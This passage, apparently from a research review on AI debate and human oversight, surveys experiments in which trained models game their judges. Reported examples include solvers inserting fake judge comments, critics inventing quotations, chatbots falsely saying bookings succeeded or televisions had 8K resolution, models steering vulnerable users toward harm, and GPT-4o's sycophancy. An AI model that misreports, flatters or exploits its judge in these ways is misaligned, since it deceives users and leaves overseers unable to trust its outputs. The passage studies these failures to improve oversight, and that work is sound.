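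Neither group trained its debaters. Carro's group assigned them sides, and Liu's group told some of them which trick to use. Training could produce debaters that find much better tricks than jargon, and opponents that are much better at exposing those tricks.

### Several judges instead of one

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues summarise this argument and set out to test it.

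The simplest case for a jury is arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers the cases where all three are right, and the second covers the cases where exactly two are. At *p* = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time, and larger juries are right more often.

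Carro and colleagues tested majority voting by sorting judges into 72 groups of three after the experiment, each made up of people who had watched the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest accuracy that any group of people reached in the study. That is a gain of only two groups both before and after the debate, too few to conclude that the weighting helps.

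Of the 324 people in the conditions that supplied these groups, 58.6% were right after the debate. By the formula, three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 62.8% of the time, and the groups' actual rate was almost the same. Most of the improvement came from the debate. Voting added about four points and required three times as many judges.

In groups that discussed the debate for three to ten minutes afterwards, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

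Adding judges can make a jury less accurate when the judges share a weakness. Suppose that each judge would be right 55% of the time, and that a trick lowers this by Liu's 8.6 points, to 46.4%. With 101 judges who vote independently, the chance of a correct majority drops from 84% to 23%. A large jury cancels the errors that differ from person to person, so its verdict depends almost entirely on the errors that most people make.

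Voudouris and colleagues ask for diverse panels of judges, not just large ones. The evidence for diversity so far comes from AI judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of different models with different personas, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Enlarging the panels from three to seven members made no significant difference. When panels of three copies had to reach agreement, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that drop came from panels in which two of the three members had instructions to hold the true general belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

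A human jury could include people with different training, so that a statistician might catch a false choice and a lawyer might catch empty jargon. It is unknown whether enough jurors would catch each flaw to decide the vote. Rewarding a debater for persuading the jury would also encourage arguments that work on both statisticians and lawyers.

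## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Experiments on training debaters use a model as the judge instead of a person, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. One of the smaller experiments used roughly 20,000 verdicts, while Michael and colleagues' study with human judges produced 250. Length is another obstacle to human judging, since an AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the largest of these experiments, expect developers to have current models judge the next generation. People would write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

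Such experiments can show whether competition leads debaters to expose each other's errors or to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but not which weaknesses a person has. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but did little for the accuracy of most weaker models, so a model judge may make debate look worse than it would be with people. But rhetorical tricks sway people too, and debaters trained for long against human judges might find better tricks than researchers have thought of. The model judges also stay fixed during training, whereas a person who had read hundreds of indignant objections would probably start to discount them.

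### Learning to quote more

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early success. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue about the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not see. One copy defended the right answer and another a tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to imitate human verdicts from earlier debate studies. At each turn a debater wrote two alternative speeches, the debate continued from both, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

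The trained debater beat its earlier self 82.5% of the time, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between trained copies. Training a lone consultant made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The debater learned to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultant learned to repeat itself. Debaters that did well with this judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o. This was much less true of consultants, which had apparently learned the quirks of one judge.

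Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading a case for each answer. The debaters had to defend the answers they were given, so the experiment could not show whether a model learns to give better answers through debate.

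### A solver and a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested that in August 2026 with problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. A single model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both sides:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
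3. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training uses both rewards to update the one model that plays both roles, but never changes the judge. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

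The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them. In actual use, developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to answer correctly.

### Holding the peak

When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or another participant. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

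Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge separated right from wrong answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$M = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores about 0. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 30 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.77 and the solver's average reward is 0.66. If the solver then learns to fool the judge into accepting 680 right answers and 240 wrong ones, its reward climbs to 0.92 while the coefficient drops to 0.29.

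In the actual experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and training on the correct answers. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that accuracy peaked higher with a critic than without one, but they note that this estimate is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

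Two percentage points is a small gain. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, because the researchers could find the peaks only by checking the correct answers. A developer who trains a model to write research plans has no such answers and sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. A critic makes stopping late much less harmful for that developer, who would otherwise need luck to stop at the peak.

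Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut each training step to a quarter of its size to keep the solver and critic stable. They also paired solvers and critics from different stages of training to check whether the two were cycling through responses to each other without improving overall. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved until about 25%. After that, both seemed to level off, with no clear cycles.

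Another result suggests why judge hacking spreads so easily. When the solver trained on correct answers, it earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few exploitable tasks in a large training set could teach a model a habit it uses everywhere.

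### The critic exploits the judge too

In the early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

This doesn't necessarily ruin training immediately. Suppose the critic's bluster leads the judge to accept only 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most of the right answers, and in the earlier example its coefficient would be only 0.35. But a right answer still earns the solver 0.35 more on average than a wrong one, compared with only 0.17 when the solver had fooled the judge. But if the critic wins nearly every time, right and wrong answers both earn almost nothing, and training no longer steers the solver toward right ones.

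Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reducing the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

The limits did not make the critic honest. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. Reward also overrode the solver's instructions, with a better result. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, and sometimes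 revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

A word limit could hide the subtle errors that debate is supposed to expose, because some real flaws take longer to explain. A critic can point out an arithmetic slip in 50 words, but may need several paragraphs to show why the central step of a long proof fails. A limit also addresses only the judge's preference for length. If a judge trusted a confident tone, developers would have to discover that weakness and then create a different rule for it.

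The critic seems to have more trouble persuading the judge than finding errors. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. A critic rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. Liu and colleagues note in their work on human judges that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

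### Other ways to protect the judge

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and asking which was better, the format that Arena uses. In this preliminary test, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

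Letting the solver reply to the critic helped only with a weaker judge, which had its private reasoning switched off and had to keep its evaluation under 50 words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge very quickly. Accuracy held up better with a critic. It held up better still when the solver could reply, nearly matching the accuracy with the normal judge and one critique. In the transcripts, however, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the reply.

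### Does the critic need training?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the verdicts without training anyone on them. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy condition, the solver defended its own answer with no critic. The researchers scored judges on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. They also looked at correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had checked the solution for itself:

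| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
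| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards a model for being wrong. The gain in the third pairing halved, to 7.3 points, when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent in each pairing, these five pairings can't show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal)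 describes the dividing line more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. This suggests a method that needs little compute, in which an ordinary model criticises each answer once. Kenton and colleagues cite another study with similar results. That study approximated training by having models write many answers and keeping those the judge rated highest. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but also selecting the most effective critiques improved it little further.

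Yet in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. The results may be compatible, because choosing the best of many answers can only find tricks that the model already uses occasionally, while longer training can build up a trick that was almost absent at the start, which a fixed critic may be unable to counter. An untrained critic may therefore suffice for labelling ordinary answers but fail against a solver that has adapted to it over thousands of steps. Training can also give the critic the advantage that Elasky and colleagues found necessary, which Kenton's model lacked at first because it was slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems.

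### Why the results differ

Another experiment from 2026 resembled Kenton and colleagues' but had a less reassuring result. The solver reportedly became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Both can happen together because, as explained above, a judge that wrongly rejects many right answers can still reward right answers more than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. The other group used easier mathematics problems, most of which its model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve. The group's judge could also tell most right answers from wrong ones, and the group limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. If most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can gain more from rhetoric. But Kenton's own critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit, so the limit on critique length may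 explain as much of the difference as the harder problems do.

Small models may not learn to debate at all. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate, where the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about QuALITY stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward near or below zero. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that larger models alone would not fix it. Their evidence for that is weak. The 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training, and in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The largest model took four days for 120 rounds of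 training.

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, and Kenton and colleagues counted only whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was faulty. They expect judges to find it harder to separate sound arguments from persuasive ones on tasks without a clear right answer. They suggest measuring progress on those tasks by using the verdicts of a stronger model judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but not those that fool both.

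## Why can a judge who cannot see later consequences pick the wrong winner?

The stories, puzzles and mathematics problems in the debate experiments all had a correct answer before the judge reached a verdict, and nothing that happened afterwards would change it. But the value of a plan or advice depends on what happens once someone follows it, and the judge usually has to pick a winner before then.

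Suppose a factory manager asks two AI systems how to save money. Plan X is to skip this year's maintenance, which saves money until a machine breaks down. Plan Y is to replace a worn part, which costs a little now and prevents the breakdown.

| Plan | Value now | Value later | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | +3 | −10 | −7 |
| Y | −1 | +5 | +4 |

A judge who sees only one step ahead compares +3 with −1 and picks X, which is the right choice based on that step alone.

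Training on such verdicts produces more plans like X. If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these points as rewards, X wins 98% of comparisons because of its four-point lead. A model that starts by proposing each plan half the time and is trained with a drift penalty of β = 1 ends up proposing X 98% of the time. The average value the judge can see rises from 1.0 to 2.9, while the average total falls from −1.5 to −6.8. Adding judges with the same horizon only makes X more certain to win.

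A longer horizon would fix this example, but a judge can still go wrong in three other ways. The contestant may hide part of what it did, it may influence the judge's prediction of the future, or the judge may keep approving after the harm has happened.

### Short-term feedback in ChatGPT

Judging responses without seeing their later consequences seems to have made ChatGPT worse in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

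The test before release measured users' reactions over about as short a period as the ratings did. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

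The update included several changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But the episode shows why a favourable user test is weak protection against this failure. If people enjoy flattery enough to reward it in training, other people will probably enjoy it in the test.

### What the judge is not shown

A judge can also be wrong about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while the judge sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log is blank, and the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

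Suppose that the installation works half the time and that a success is worth 6 points. A failure with an error message is worth −5, and one without a message is worth −6 because the user can't tell what went wrong. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A judge who sees a blank log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so the judge values the log at −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the judge sees it |
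|---|---:|---:|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

An agent can win easily by hiding its errors. It would benefit from showing them only if the judge suspected a hidden failure behind more than 83% of blank logs.

Lang and colleagues express the judge's view of an episode as

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

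Here *s* is everything that happened, *O*(*s*) is the part the judge sees, *B* is the judge's belief about what might have happened given that part, and *G* is the true value. With unlimited verdicts, ordinary RLHF favours the agent with the highest average *G*_obs, not the highest average *G*. The difference between them is the judge's error, which is either an overestimate, *E*⁺, or an underestimate, *E*⁻:

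$$G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Suppose the agent that RLHF favours is not truly the best, and the truly best agent does not look best to the judge. The RLHF agent then looks better than the truly best agent but is worse, so the gap between appearance and value must be larger for it on average. By the equation, the judge must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues' main theorem is therefore that such an agent always shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because the judge overestimates it more, as with the hidden errors. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

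Suspicion only partly protects a judge from picking the wrong winner. If the judge assumes that an agent with a blank log did no work, the judge rewards agents for filling their logs with evidence of work, even if nobody wants to read it.

Developers could instead adjust the training for what the judge can and can't see, which helps but can't recover information that the verdicts never contained. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had chosen to discard errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 6 points, the cases average 6 points. Each could be worth 6, or one could be worth 0 and the other 12, and more comparisons of the same kind can't show which. In four small simulations, training that allowed for the judge's limited view found the best behaviour in three, though once by luck, while ordinary RLHF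 never found it.

The theorem assumes that the judge weighs possibilities consistently, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. It also applies to a judge who doesn't know the agent's habits. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would value blank logs correctly on average, so the problem would disappear. But training changes the agent's habits, so a judge's experience with an earlier version may mislead them about the current one.

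Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of deception in a language model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

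The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking at all. A user would eventually find out about a missing ticket, but might never learn why the model had talked them out of a trip.

### Influencing the prediction

When the relevant facts lie in the future, the judge has to predict them, and the contestant is often the judge's main source of information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways to value an answer. Its foresight value is

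$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

and its hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

In both formulas, *s* is the state of the world, such as what a television can really do, and *z* is the person's state of mind after hearing the contestant. *EU* is the expected benefit, given *s* and what a person in state of mind *z* will do. The formulas differ only in where *s* comes from. For foresight value, it comes from *b*, the person's beliefs, which depend on *z*, while for hindsight value it comes from *P*, which stands for real outcomes or a simulation that doesn't depend on what the contestant said.

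Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth +1, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Of televisions like the one on offer, 10% have it. Contestant A assures the customer that this one does, which raises the customer's estimate of the chance to 90%, and the customer buys it. Contestant B says it probably doesn't, and the customer buys nothing.

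| Contestant | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

A judge who votes immediately picks A, while one who waits until the television is unboxed usually picks B. A could raise its foresight value further by sounding more certain, but sales talk can't change the 10%. Persuasion can affect hindsight value by changing what the customer does, but it raises that value only if the customer does something better as a result.

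Liang and colleagues found something close to this example when they trained models on immediate ratings of shopping advice. One model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In a test with real people, advice from a model trained this way scored 3.74 out of 5 immediately after the decision, but 2.65 once buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

Hindsight also has a horizon. In the factory example, a manager who waits to see the first saving and then votes still picks X. Liang and colleagues assume that value arriving one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. If the value of each step lies between *r*_min and *r*_max, looking back over *N* steps misjudges the difference between two strategies by at most

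$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and values between −1 and 1, the possible error is 6.3 points after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 120 points after 50 steps. How long a judge needs to wait therefore depends heavily on how much the distant future counts. A short wait looks safe when γ is low because late harm then gets little weight.

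### Approval after the harm

Waiting helps only if the person's later verdict is better than the earlier one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that government agents were following them. In others, it wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic interest.

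Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for beliefs, moral judgments and actions alike. But where there were signs that the distortion had actually happened, the ratings depended on its type:

| What happened | Share of the 1.5 million conversations | Users' later attitude | Thumbs-up rate among rated conversations |
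|---|---:|---|---|
| The user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | Most still believed it | Above average |
| The user acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written | 0.018% | Many regretted it | Well below average |

Letting users vote again later would correct the verdict on a message that ended a friendship. But a user who still believes a conspiracy theory will still think the answer about it was right, even after cutting off relatives or losing money because of the theory. Claude usually went wrong by agreeing too readily with what users already suspected, and it rarely made up facts.

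The contrast in the table is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify distorted actions. People who regretted their new beliefs may have said so elsewhere, or to nobody. Each rating covered a whole conversation, with no record of how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the favourable ratings from people who had acted on false beliefs are evidence that experience doesn't always correct approval.

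Williams and colleagues created a similar problem in one of their simulations. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, though many harmful habits do feel good long before they do damage. They suggest that a model could learn to identify the users most likely to enjoy the harmful choice at first and encourage only them.

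A contestant can also change what the judge wants. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally wanted a person. In a further study, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only if the conversations were personal.

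These people may have found the AI better than they expected, and so learned something useful. But a developer who counts a return visit as approval can't tell whether people came back for that reason or because they were growing dependent on the AI.

### Why competition makes this worse

A single AI system can cause any of these failures. Competition adds pressure towards them because the contestant that looks best to the judge wins. How good a contestant looks is its true value plus the judge's error, so a contest selects for errors in the contestant's favor as well as for true value.

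Suppose the judge picks the best-looking of ten contestants. The next table measures true quality and the judge's overestimate on the same scale, assumes that both follow a bell curve, and shows how far the winner is from the average contestant:

| How the contestants vary | Winner's true quality | Judge's overestimate of the winner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equally in quality and in the judge's error | +1.1 | +1.1 |
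| Three times as much in the judge's error | +0.5 | +4.4 |
| The same, but misleading contestants tend to be worse (correlation −0.5) | −0.3 | +4.4 |

In the first case, the judge picks the better contestant, though its real lead is only half as large as it looks. In the last, picking at random would work better than relying on the judge. This happens when a contestant has to sacrifice quality to look good, as plan X does by skipping maintenance. The judge's error also matters more when the contestants are models of similar ability, because the real difference between them is small.

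The problem gets worse when the contestants are trained, because they can change their strategy. If both systems in the factory example can propose either plan, each wins more often with X, whatever the other proposes. Both therefore settle on X, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither can win more verdicts by changing alone. Each wins half the time, as it would if both proposed Y, but the manager gets −7 instead of +4. The contest is zero-sum between the two systems, and their payoffs don't include the manager's loss.

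A model can also learn to target the few judges who reward harmful answers. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model played a therapist, and only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change. When the researchers let a similarly trained model reason privately before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

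Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to prevent harmful advice, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. These experiments used simulated users, since testing such a model on vulnerable people would be unethical. Paid judges should be harder to target than users, because a model normally knows nothing about the judge who will read its answer. Without that knowledge, it can exploit only weaknesses that many judges share, like those Wen and colleagues found in people checking programs under time pressure.

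### Honest and dishonest advisers

An honest opponent could warn the manager about the −10, but the manager would then have to decide whose prediction to believe. Volunteers have tested this situation in chess. A weak player faced a computer and took advice from three stronger players, one of whom was honest while the other two secretly tried to make the player lose.

The player won the first game. The dishonest advisers had suggested mostly good moves early on to gain trust, and the computer later made several mistakes. But afterwards the player gave one of the dishonest advisers a 70% chance of being the honest one. That adviser had once talked the player out of a poor move that the honest adviser recommended.

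In the second game, a beginner played with stronger advisers and lost. One move resembled plan X. A dishonest adviser urged the beginner to capture a rook, while the honest one insisted that this was a terrible blunder. The beginner was short of time and took the rook, and the computer immediately took the beginner's queen. A rook is usually worth 5 points and a queen 9, so the move gained 5 points and then lost 9.

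The honest adviser had seen the danger but couldn't prove it in a way the beginner could follow. The advisers were so much more skilled than the beginner that they could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead. They had to appeal to general principles, which a dishonest adviser can do just as easily.

Two games are very weak evidence. The beginner also had trouble with chess notation and thought there was only one liar. Still, chess is in one way an easy test for the judge, because the player could see how each adviser's earlier suggestions had turned out. Someone who asks once whether to sell a house has no such record.

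### When quick approval is good enough

People often foresee consequences well. Someone choosing between two drafts of a letter, for instance, knows the recipient and can guess how they will react to each. RLHF probably wouldn't have produced models that so many people find useful if people couldn't usually tell good help from bad. Even when explaining what went wrong with GPT-4o, OpenAI called user ratings "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

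Sharma and colleagues' results give some support to this view. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe type, was possible in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even counting moderate cases, the risk of any distortion was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use, compared with about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. This roughly matches where quick verdicts should work and fail, since a programmer can often run the code within minutes, but the effects of advice to leave a partner take months to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. However, the researchers looked only for distortion, not for all bad advice, so code with a security flaw that surfaces a year later wouldn't count.

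They also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would encourage distortion. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, had Claude answer each up to 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answer. The chosen answers were about as likely to support distortion as Claude's ordinary answers. A developer's full training method can therefore be less harmful than raw user ratings would suggest, though this one didn't correct the problem.

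Human approval may become less reliable once AI systems are trained on it. Suppose that quick approval is right in 95 of 100 cases, gaining 1 point each time, and wrong in the other five, losing 10 points each time. Following it gains 45 points overall. If training on approval then makes the misleading cases three times as common, following it loses 65 points per 100 cases, even though people are no worse at foreseeing consequences than before.

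Liang and colleagues' test with people suggests that training a model on users' immediate ratings can weaken the link between those ratings and how much users really benefit. The two were significantly correlated when the model had trained on feedback informed by later outcomes, but not when it had trained on immediate ratings. Only about 100 people tried each model, so the lack of a significant correlation doesn't prove that the link had disappeared. But if training can weaken the link, a developer who finds that immediate ratings track benefit in today's model has to check again after training the next one on those ratings.

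## Can the verdict take later outcomes into account?

The most direct way to include later outcomes in a verdict is to wait for them, but training needs thousands of verdicts, and a developer who waits a year for each one will have replaced the model by then. Waiting can also mean letting people follow bad advice to learn that it was bad. Liang and colleagues try to avoid both problems with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which simulates the outcome and shows it to the judge before the verdict.

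### Judging after a simulated outcome

Most of their experiments took place in an invented online shop. The chatbot knows the features and prices of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. Each comparison has four steps:

1. A customer with one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. In each store, the customer buys one of the products or nothing.
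3. A simulator reveals the result, for instance whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The customer says which store gave the better service.

Ordinary RLHF uses the same comparison without step 3. The researchers needed 10,000 comparisons to train a chatbot, so they had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play both the customer and the simulator. To check the model's choices against people's, they gave each of ten scenarios to 30 people. In all ten, most people preferred the same store as the model, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

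A separate score, which played no part in training, measured how well customers really did:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If two televisions meet the requirement and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

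Now suppose that the customer needs 8K resolution and none of the three televisions has it. The first store's chatbot says that two of them do, so the customer buys one and scores −1. The second store's chatbot admits that none does, so the customer leaves without buying and scores 0. The first store wins if the customer judges right after the conversations, and the second wins if the customer judges after step 3 reveals the resolution. A chatbot trained on the immediate judgments made the false promise, while one trained on the later judgments told the truth.

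The next table gives average results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, in simulated shopping. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| When the judge gave the verdict | Simulator | Satisfaction | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before the outcome | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the outcome | Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, and they were almost perfectly satisfied. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have chosen that chatbot. The hindsight scores look low partly because customers can't score above 0 when no product suits them.

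Immediate feedback did less damage (−0.51) when the researchers used DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. The −0.71 came from a method in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers for a reward model to score, which presumably gives it more chances to find answers that please without helping. Hindsight also improved results when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses. Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% before training, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight.

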